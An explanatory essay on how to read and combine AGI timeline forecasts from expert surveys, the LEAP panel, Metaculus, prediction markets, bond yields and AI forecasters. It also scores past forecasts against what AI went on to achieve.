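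In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. A typical expert's range therefore leaves out much of the group's uncertainty. If the two parts are equal and independent, the standard deviation of the combined distribution is √2 (about 1.4) times that of a typical expert's distribution.

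The panel's AGI forecasts in the first section come from its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and used the Forecasting Research Institute's strict definition. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

Multiplying the probabilities at the experts' median and quartiles by 80% gives rough unconditional figures of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The hazard rate is then about 1.6% a year until 2039 and about 2.6% a year afterwards. In a forecast based on computing power, the hazard rate would usually peak while spending is growing fastest and then fall. Most of the difference between the two forecasts before 2040 depends on whether the spending boom makes arrival especially likely, so combining them requires a judgment on that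 question.

The institute has also measured how the panel's expectations are changing. It uses the Technological Richter Scale, the writer Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Panelists gave probabilities for AI's level in 2040, first in summer 2025 and again in the eighth wave.

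| Group | Mean expected level, 2025 | Mean expected level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

These changes are modest given how quickly AI advanced over the nine months. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. But more people now see AI as comparable to electricity (level 8). The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%, and level 8 replaced level 7 as the superforecasters' most common choice.

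Experts gave a mean 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10, which is close to the definition of transformative AI, by 2040. This is higher than the 20% chance of agreement on AGI by 2039, though the comparison is imperfect because the 20% comes from medians. The difference suggests that many experts expect AI to transform society before it meets the panel's AGI definition, or before the panel agrees that it has.

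### Predicting what a panel will decide

The Forecasting Research Institute lets a future panel decide some questions because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed. The panel's vote gives the institute a clear result to score forecasts against. But predicting the vote is different from predicting the event, and the institute confused the two in an early report.

In the first wave, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress. The institute originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario by 2030. After a reader, Yarrow Bouchard, noticed a problem, the blogger titotal showed that the institute had asked panelists to estimate what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. The institute corrected the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid".

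Suppose that an expert really does see a 23% chance of rapid progress. The expert thinks 90% of panelists will vote for "rapid" if it happens, and 20% will vote for it even if it doesn't. The expected share of the vote is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

An expert who understood the question and wanted the best score would answer 36%, because the institute scored answers by squared error. If it had used absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case. An expert who misread the question would probably answer 23%. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading it, so it is unclear what the average answer of 23% means.

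The institute's Ezra Karger defended this type of question by describing a stubborn panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Asking that person what everyone else will decide produces a more useful answer. titotal replied that an answer of 50% could come from someone who trusts the panel and thinks rapid progress is as likely as not, or from someone who thinks the panel will vote at random. titotal suggested asking about the event and the vote separately. This seems the best solution because it keeps one question that the institute can score and another that readers can understand.

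The AGI question in the eighth wave avoids the worst of this problem because it asks for a probability and a year instead of a share of the vote. But the year is still the one in which most panelists will agree that AGI has arrived, which may be some time after the first system meets the definition. If a forecaster expects AGI in 2045 and thinks the panel will take five years to accept it, the correct answer is 2050. The forecaster also has to guess who would be voting, because the panel's current schedule ends in 2028.

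Researchers already disagree about whether AGI exists. In October 2026 Cybernews polled 103 of them, using a looser definition based on the abilities of a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years, while 52.4% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is too small to tell us much about the field, but the split shows that a panel might argue at length over a system that some members consider good enough to count as AGI.

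### What AI researchers know about dates

"Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI", the paper reporting the 2023 survey, warns against treating experts' predictions as a reliable guide to the truth, as quoted by Gizmodo. It says researchers' familiarity with the technology and its past progress still puts them in a good position to make educated guesses. That is reasonable for technical questions, such as whether a known weakness looks fixable. But a date for HLMI also depends on investment, chip production, regulation and how work in every other occupation is done, and machine learning researchers have no special knowledge of most of these.

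The wording effects also suggest that many researchers have no fixed view about the date, since someone who did should give roughly the same distribution however the question is worded. Experts also disagree widely about narrower questions. In 2025 the median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, but a quarter of the experts gave at least 81% and another quarter gave 30% or less.

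Expertise may matter more when it includes access to unreleased systems. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies. Company researchers know more about the latest models, but they may have joined because they already expected rapid progress, and they have a financial interest in it.

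The first LEAP results seem to contradict this. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. But only 20 of the 76 industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the industry average could easily mask a difference between these companies and everyone else. Murphy and colleagues did find that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI company heads.

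### Missing respondents and old answers

The AI Impacts surveys have the same gap. Portfolio notes that the team that ran the 2024 survey thinks it probably under-represents researchers at frontier companies, because these companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its respondents. If the interviews by Field and colleagues are a good guide, including more of these researchers would move the forecast dates earlier.

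People who choose to answer may also differ from those who don't. "Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI", the paper on the 2023 survey, reports that most groups responded at similar rates, although researchers with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted. These checks cover characteristics that could be looked up, such as seniority, so they can't show whether people who expect AGI soon were more eager to reply.

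In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked how large such a bias could be. One of his examples concerned the 40% of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome, and supposed that worried researchers were three times as likely to answer. In that case their true share of the field would be

0.40 / (0.40 + 3 × 0.60) = 18%.

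The same arithmetic applies to dates. If researchers who expect HLMI within 20 years were twice as likely as others to respond, and they made up half of the respondents, they would be only a third of the field. Nobody has shown a bias of this size, but with a response rate of 10% or 15% it is hard to rule out.

A larger sample doesn't remove this kind of bias. AI Impacts' *FAQ* compares the 2023 survey with another that had 53% more respondents but a response rate of only 4% and no reported effort to measure the bias. The FAQ's author ran the 2023 survey and so isn't neutral, but the response rates support the comparison.

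Surveys can also be out of date by the time they are published. AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, asked for newer surveys, and Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, replied in July 2025 that the 2024 results should be out soon. They came out in September 2026, 21 months after people answered. OpenAI's o1, released in the month of the survey, had a time horizon of about 40 minutes, while GPT-6 Astra's is about a working week. The median of 2042 is therefore weak evidence of what researchers think now, though it is good evidence of their views at the end of 2024.

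A forecaster can use an old survey as a starting point and update it. The 2023 answers gave about a 20% chance of HLMI by 2031, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose the forecaster thinks everything learned since October 2023 is three times as probable if HLMI arrives by 2031 as if it doesn't. The odds become 3 to 4, and the probability rises to 43%. The factor of three is made up for this example. In choosing a real one, the forecaster must not count the release of ChatGPT or GPT-4 as new evidence, because the respondents already knew about both.

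## Using forecasting platforms and markets

The answers in the latest AI Impacts survey were 21 months old when they came out. Users of a forecasting platform can change their forecasts any day, and the combined forecast changes with them. Prediction markets also let people profit by correcting a price they think is wrong. Both methods work well for elections and other events a few months away, but an AGI question may stay open for decades, which gives people much less reason to answer it carefully.

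### How Metaculus combines and scores forecasts

Metaculus users answer date questions with a probability distribution. They can combine up to five bell-shaped curves with different weights, so someone who expects AGI either around 2029 or after 2045 can enter a distribution with two peaks.

The site then publishes a "community prediction". For yes-or-no questions this is a weighted median of users' probabilities, but for distributions Metaculus averages the curves, much as AI Impacts does. Only each user's latest forecast counts. The site numbers these from oldest to newest and gives the nth a weight proportional to

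e^√n.

With 1,800 forecasters, the newest 60 or so forecasts have half of the total weight, and the newest 200 have more than 90%. This weighting stops abandoned forecasts from keeping the predicted date from changing, but it also means the combined forecast mostly reflects the views of one or two hundred recent forecasters.

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that every score starts from the logarithm of the probability a user gave to the actual outcome (for dates, the probability density). The Baseline score compares this with the result of spreading the probability evenly over the range, and the Peer score compares it with other users' results. Both are averages over the question's whole scheduled life, so a good forecast earns more if the user makes it early.

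### What the two AGI questions require

The weaker question now asks about the first "weakly general" AI. An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?*, requires a single system to:

- pass for human in conversation, consistently and to the standard once set for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former competition for chatbots;
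- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, using only images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

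The stronger question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, requires a single system to:

- reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions designed to expose a machine;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, when given suitable robotic hardware and written instructions;
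- average at least 90% on a large set of questions from many academic and professional fields, compiled by Dan Hendrycks and others;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS with its first answer.

The knowledge test in the stronger Metaculus question used to be harder. A copy of the question on Manifold, a play-money market, requires an average of 90% and at least 75% in every field, but the February 2026 text, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, requires only the 90% average. Forecasts on the two sites are therefore for slightly different events.

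### How one test can keep a question open

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, counted three of the weaker question's four tests as passed, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd test and GPT-4 with the SAT. By his count, the arrival of "weakly general" AI depended only on the remaining test, a 1984 Atari game, even though AI systems now solve important open problems in mathematics.

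AI companies have little reason to run that test. A program built only for Atari games wouldn't count, and a company gains few customers by showing that its general model can explore all 24 rooms.

Suppose a capable system already exists, but each year there is only a 40% chance that someone tests it on the game and publishes the result. From the end of 2026, the median wait for the demonstration would be ln 0.5 / ln 0.6, or about 1.4 years. The forecast would then be spring 2028, even if everyone agreed that the capability already existed.

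Mollick's other three passes are also open to dispute. A model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten SAT exams. *On the Loebner Silver Prize a Turing test* argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one, and notes that the Loebner competition ended after 2019. Metaculus' question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) resolved as "ambiguous".

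A credible statement by the developers that their system could pass every test can settle either question without a demonstration, and so can a committee of the question's author and two AI experts. The official date is then the day when someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, so a ruling in 2028 could give the answer as 2026. A forecaster therefore has to consider how strictly the judges will read the rules as well as what AI can do.

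### The latest dates

In mid-2026 Metaculus users had a median of 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI, with quartiles of 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029. For general AI the median was 8 November 2030, with quartiles of 26 March 2028 and October 2036. (It had been April 2033 in February.)

The lower quartile for weakly general AI has now passed. If the probability was spread evenly between the published quartiles, about 30% of it fell before 5 December 2026. A forecaster who thinks no system had qualified by then should remove that 30% and rescale the rest, which moves the median to about the end of 2028. The adjustment is wrong if the judges later decide an existing system qualifies.

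Another question asks how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligent AI will appear. The median is 28 months, with quartiles of about 8 and 117 months. Adding the median to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. The sum is approximate, and only 357 people answered this question, but it is hard to believe that superintelligence will arrive before an AI that can assemble a model Ferrari. The general AI date probably includes time for someone to arrange the tests, and people who use it as a forecast of AGI should allow for that.

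### Why distant questions attract weak forecasts

Metaculus users have very little to gain from accuracy on these questions. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (Anthony, 2020) has a closing date of 1 January 2200. If a question resolves early, the site counts the remaining time as a score of zero. This rule stops people from raising their scores by giving a high probability while the question can only resolve "yes" and lowering it near the deadline, but it makes the rewards tiny when the deadline is 180 years after the opening date.

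Suppose a user joins in December 2026, makes the best forecast the site allows, and the event happens in September 2027. The forecast was active for nine months of the question's 180 years, or 0.4% of the time, so the highest possible Baseline score falls from 183 points to less than one. An equally good forecast on a four-month question could earn the full 183.

Forecasters can earn a respectable score without doing any research by copying the community prediction. Tournament organisers often hide the community prediction at first for this reason, but it has been visible on the AGI questions for years. Many apparently separate forecasts may therefore repeat the same number.

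The people who choose to answer are unusual too. Metaculus describes its community as often inspired by altruistic causes, and a question about AGI is likely to attract people who already take the idea seriously. Averaging their forecasts won't remove any bias they share.

Neither AGI question has resolved, so we can't yet tell whether the forecast dates are well calibrated, however many people have contributed. The closest evidence is from narrower AI questions. In an early analysis by Metaculus, the community's Brier score on these was 0.207, not much better than the 0.25 that comes from always saying 50%. Its score on all questions that resolved in 2021 was 0.108. This comparison gives no reason to trust the site more on AI than on other subjects, though the AI questions may have been harder.

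### Real-money and play-money markets

On Kalshi and Polymarket, traders buy contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents roughly corresponds to a 60% probability. Someone with good information can bet more, which Metaculus doesn't allow. A critic quoted in *Metaculus and medians* complains that a person who knows nothing about a topic therefore counts as much as an expert. *Metaculus and medians* replies that giving each user one vote and taking the median keeps out people with absurd views, however much they would bet. On a set of questions that appeared on both Metaculus and Manifold, Metaculus was more accurate on average.

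Betting real money improves a market's forecasts most when many people trade. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* had about $319,000 in trades across all its outcomes. For the most likely range, $1.50–1.75 trillion, a "yes" contract cost 68.3 cents and a "no" contract 37.3 cents. Buying both cost $1.056 and paid exactly $1, so the price could be wrong by several percentage points before anyone could profit from correcting it.

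The contract also has to describe the event being forecast. Kalshi has listed contracts on whether OpenAI will announce that it has achieved AGI. Such an announcement depends on the company's lawyers and investors as well as on what its models can do.

Long waits are also a problem because traders could earn interest on their money elsewhere. Suppose a contract pays a dollar at the end of 2030 if AGI exists by then, everyone thinks this is 60% likely, and safe investments pay 4% a year. Over four years, a dollar invested safely grows to $1.17, so buying "yes" is worthwhile only below 0.60/1.17, or 51 cents. Buying "no" is worthwhile only below 0.40/1.17, or 34 cents, which means "yes" must cost more than 66 cents. If "yes" costs between 51 and 66 cents, nobody has a reason to trade.

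In general, with probability p, interest rate r and T years to wait, the price q can stay anywhere in the range

p/(1 + r)ᵀ ≤ q ≤ 1 − (1 − p)/(1 + r)ᵀ.

The effect is worse for unlikely events. If everyone thinks AGI by 2030 is 5% likely, "yes" can stay as high as 19 cents, because traders correcting the price would have to buy "no" for more than 80 cents and hold it for four years to earn less than the bank pays. Kalshi and Polymarket have paid interest on some long-dated positions, which narrows the range of prices that can persist. Traders can also sell early, but they then depend on someone else agreeing with them.

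A bet on AGI has another peculiarity, which is that AGI may change what money is worth to the winner. Suppose an extra dollar would be worth half as much in a world with AGI, because everyone would be richer. Even without interest, a trader who thinks AGI is 60% likely would pay only

(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4) = 43 cents.

Manifold users bet with play money, so both lost interest and lost bets matter less to them. The site also displays an average year instead of a median. An 80% chance of 2029 and a 20% chance of 2099 give an average of 2043, although the event will probably happen 14 years earlier. In May 2026, Manifold's *AGI When?*, which asks about an adversarial Turing test, showed 2046. Its copy of the stronger Metaculus question, with only 23 traders, has shown 2036, even though that question also requires the model car and the other tests. The easier event should not have a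 later date, so neither number deserves much weight.

### Small teams

A forecaster can also consult a few people with excellent records instead of a large crowd. In January 2023, Samotsvety, a small group that won the CSET-Foretell forecasting tournament, gave roughly a 30% chance of AGI by 2030, with AGI defined by a demanding Turing test. Members of a small team can agree on exactly what the question means and challenge one another's reasoning, which 1,800 strangers on a forecasting platform rarely do.

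Samotsvety's forecasters may also share blind spots. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, and Sempere, who reviewed Epoch's Direct Approach, have both been members of the team. Someone who treats Samotsvety's forecast and the AI Futures Project's forecast as independent is partly counting Lifland twice.

A commenter on *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best* says the fair comparison is between groups with the same budget, such as five experts at $200 an hour and 200 anonymous users who work for almost nothing. The experts' advantage is uncertain for AGI dates, because they earned their reputations on questions that resolved within months or a few years.

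### What interest rates imply

Few people bet on AGI directly, but trillions of dollars are invested in government bonds. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* (2023) that bond prices already contain a forecast. (The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices reflect what investors know.)

Their argument starts with saving. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save today, and so do people who expect to be dead. If investors believed that transformative AI was coming, whether it turned out well or badly, they would lend less and borrow more, and long-term interest rates would rise. The usual equation is

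r = ρ + θg + δ,

where r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth of consumption, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 1%, θ at 1 and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. If everyone became sure of 10% growth, it would be 11%.

Long-term real interest rates in the United States were only about 1.5% when the essay appeared. The authors found that, across countries, real rates had tended to be higher when people expected faster growth. They concluded that markets were not pricing in transformative AI within 30 years, and that anyone who disagreed could profit by betting that rates would rise.

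The argument is strong evidence against near-certainty, but much weaker evidence against a moderate probability. Suppose investors think there is a probability p that, by the time a bond matures in T years, AI will have made money worthless to them through abundance or extinction. The bond keeps its full value in every other case, so its price falls by a fraction p, and its yearly yield rises by

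−ln(1 − p) / T.

This is the largest possible effect, because money can't be worth less than nothing.

| Probability of transformative AI before the bond matures | Greatest rise in a 10-year yield | Greatest rise in a 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23 points | 7.7 points |

Government deficits, ageing populations and central banks can move real rates by about a percentage point, so the yield on a 30-year bond can't tell us whether investors give transformative AI a 20% chance or have never thought about it. Low 10-year yields are more informative, because they make it hard to believe that investors see an even chance of such an extreme change within a decade.

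Investors might also expect AGI soon without expecting anything so extreme. The median Metaculus forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI is 7.4%, although only 35 people answered. Growth at that rate would raise interest rates in the years after AGI but affect today's long-term yields much less than explosive growth would.

Critics also dispute how AI would affect saving. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs might save more, which would push interest rates down. If most of the gains went to a few owners of AI companies, growth in average consumption would be a poor guide to the typical saver's consumption. Companies that borrow heavily to build data centers push rates up even if their lenders doubt that AGI is near. Interest rates are therefore ambiguous evidence about whether AGI is near, whether they rise or stay low.

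Investors may also be wrong. The paper argues that a few well-funded investors who saw the mistake could profit as soon as others noticed it, long before AGI arrived. That is true, but someone who bets against bonds in 2027 may run out of money before being proved right in 2034. Bond prices are probably best treated as a reason to doubt very confident short timelines, with a fairly small Bayes factor.

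### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast short-range events about as well as skilled people. They read the news, look up past cases and give a probability with an explanation. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus compared a team of the best AI systems with ten of its professional forecasters on 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The AI team scored 1.25 points below the professionals, with a 95% interval from 4.87 below to 2.37 above. A year earlier, the gap was 20 points. Roughly, the AI team typically gave the actual outcome a probability 1% lower than the professionals did, compared with 18% lower the year before.

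The individual professionals still did better than the individual AI systems that spring, taking the first nine places. But Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026. One man in Texas built the winning system with less than 150 hours of work. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute had also found that AI systems matched superforecasters on its own changing set of questions.

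The cup's questions resolve within four months, and forecasting gets harder with distance. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters were about as good at telling which events would happen when looking 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were when looking 60 days ahead. Nobody has comparable results for AI systems over five or ten years, because capable systems haven't existed for that long. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting company Mantic, thinks people still have an advantage over AI when forecasting that far ahead.

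The habits that win short tournaments may also be wrong for forecasting AGI. In its standard instructions, Metaculus tells its AI systems to give extra weight to the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is good advice for forecasting next quarter's car deliveries. But if the question is whether AI will speed up its own development, a forecaster who starts by expecting slow change has already assumed much of the answer.

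Human superforecasters have had similar trouble predicting AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that they underestimated the previous 18 months of progress more than AI experts did. These misses may be one large error instead of many independent ones, because AI's abilities tend to improve together. Even so, if superforecasters are unusually bad at predicting AI, matching them on general questions is weak evidence of being able to predict it well.

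Developers can test an AI forecaster on the past by giving it only information from before a chosen date. For example, they could limit it to information available in 2022 and ask what AI would be able to do by 2026, provided its training data didn't include the answer. This test would be more relevant than another four-month tournament, though it still couldn't include a case in which AGI arrived.

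Metaculus' new AI tool, Autocast, will forecast almost anything, including long-range questions. Hanania used it in *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections* to ask whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100. Such an answer takes minutes, while a forecast from human superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000. For now, AI forecasters are more useful for the inputs to a timeline, such as the leading AI companies' revenue next spring or the next model's time horizon, because those questions resolve soon enough to check the forecasts.

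## Scoring past forecasts and combining the methods

Nobody can yet score a forecast that puts AGI in 2035, but many other AI forecasts have reached their deadlines. The oldest ones give little reason to trust experts. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared past predictions of human-level AI. According to BreezyScroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*, research from that year found that experts' long-term predictions were no more accurate than the public's.

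Until AGI exists, a record of forecasts for its arrival can only show which ones were too early. Anyone who predicted AGI for 1990 was wrong, but nobody can yet show that a prediction of 2060 is too late. Questions with near deadlines are a fairer test because forecasters can miss in either direction.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked many such questions. It collected forecasts from 169 domain experts and superforecasters, and 38 of its 172 questions have now resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

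| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50.

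Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical individual did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median showed no sign of being more accurate than the trend rule.

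### One year ahead

In the winter of 2024–25, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 responded. Epoch AI analysed the results. Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030, so the group already believed in fast progress.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
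|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

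The FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect, but some respondents could use a result that earlier respondents hadn't seen. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) explains that OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. Before the forecast year began, o3 had scored 24% on FrontierMath, which was already above the median forecast of those who answered before the announcement, according to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*.

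The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9, and about half of this came from the starting figure. The survey used a baseline of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true figure for the end of the year was about $6.4 billion, which accounts for a factor of 1.36. The remaining factor of 1.40 was a forecasting error, because the median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold and it grew 4.75-fold. Checking that the baseline is up to date is therefore an easy way to improve a forecast.

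Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. Their median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score of these medians is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to judge the respondents' accuracy.

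### Panel forecasts that AI overtook in 2026

Forecasters on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and in the AI Impacts survey missed by more, and nearly always in the same direction.

| Forecast | Who made it, and when | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | Median expert, November–December 2025 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | Todd, after joining the panel in August 2025 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
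| $90 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | Median expert, April–May 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May |
| AI solves a famous open mathematical problem in about 2054 | Median AI researcher, December 2024 | September 2026 |

Todd's FrontierMath forecast was higher than most of the panel's, so the typical panelist missed by more than the table shows. Todd blames two habits for the error. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the faster trend and the older one. Todd also treated benchmark scores as if they rose in equal steps, when a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

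The time-horizon forecast probably involved a similar mistake. Forecasting Research Institute told panelists that the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. To reach 3.4 hours by the end of December, it would have to double every seven months. That was METR's estimate for the whole period since 2019, but its estimate for recent models was about half as long. A doubling every 3.6 months would have given 7.5 hours. The model that spoiled the forecast was Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added while the survey was still open. (Naam's figure for it, used earlier, is about 4 hours.)

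LiveCodeBench Pro is weaker evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems for the third quarter of 2025. A commenter points out that there were only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five. The standard error is about 12 percentage points, so the model might have scored 20% or 45% on another set. Todd gives a higher figure, 53%, for the end of 2025. With either score, AI passed the experts' median forecast for 2026 before that year began and at least matched their median for 2030.

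The largest miss was on the mathematical question. The researchers' median date for AI solving a long-standing problem like those on the Millennium Prize list was 2054, but AI solved one of the listed problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, 28 years earlier. The panel's experts were much more optimistic in 2025, with a median forecast of a 60% chance by 2040. Assuming a constant hazard rate, that still implies only about a 7% chance by September 2026. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027.

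In January 2025 the head of Google DeepMind said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the prize problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Panelists with high forecasts often cited this statement, while those with low forecasts mostly ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk. OpenAI, rather than DeepMind, was the first to solve one, only a few months later than he had suggested.

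### Forecasts that came too soon

AI company leaders were the main group to expect too much, and Todd thinks they were only slightly early. Todd's rule of thumb is that something they promised in six months usually took six to 18. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted at Davos in January 2026 that AI would handle most software engineering from start to finish within six to 12 months. That prediction is still open, and stretching its timeline by up to a factor of three gives a range from mid-2026 to the beginning of 2029. The rule is based on a short period of unusually fast progress, so it may not work for promises about the 2030s.

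Forecasters also expected the public to react sooner than it did. The AI Digest respondents' forecast for the share of Americans who would name technology as the top national problem was about three times too high. Some respondents gave more than 5% because they expected job losses and safety worries to get people's attention. People who think about AI all day can easily make this kind of error. The survey question was also a poor measure of interest in AI, since someone can worry a great deal about AI and still name the cost of living as the top problem.

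Most forecasters were right not to predict large early effects on economic output and employment. Todd also expected in 2025 that the economy would mostly continue as normal for a while, and by October 2026 there were still no large effects. The common complaint that forecasters overestimate AI was wrong about its abilities and revenue but right about public opinion.

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026 show how uneven progress can be. In January she chose five kinds of task and named an easier task in each, which she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and a harder one at about 20%. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives her assessment in August:

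- AI had solved every problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and finished a Pokémon game, which were two of the easier tasks.
- In her view it had also met the harder mathematical test "in spirit" by proving new results, though it might not be able to write a publishable paper about them.
- It had no documented success at organising a child's birthday party, and was nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests.

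Overall, she thought the milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her numerical forecasts were mixed too. Planned Obsolescence gives her January median for the top Epoch Capabilities Index score at the end of 2026 as 169, and GPT-6 Astra has reached 166. But her median for the longest 50% time horizon was 24 hours, and GPT-6 Astra's is about a working week.

Other forecasters publish a simple count of hits. State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. A 48% hit rate would be excellent for predictions that each had a 20% chance and poor for predictions that each had an 80% chance, so we can learn little from the count without probabilities. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) similarly grades "Situational Awareness", a widely read 2024 essay that predicted AGI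 by 2027. It judges three of the essay's main predictions on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade. The AGI prediction is among those that nobody can settle yet.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to check because it describes the path to superintelligence month by month, with numbers. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the scenario's first nine months with reality and found that measured progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. The group calculates a pace for each prediction, where 1 means exactly on schedule.

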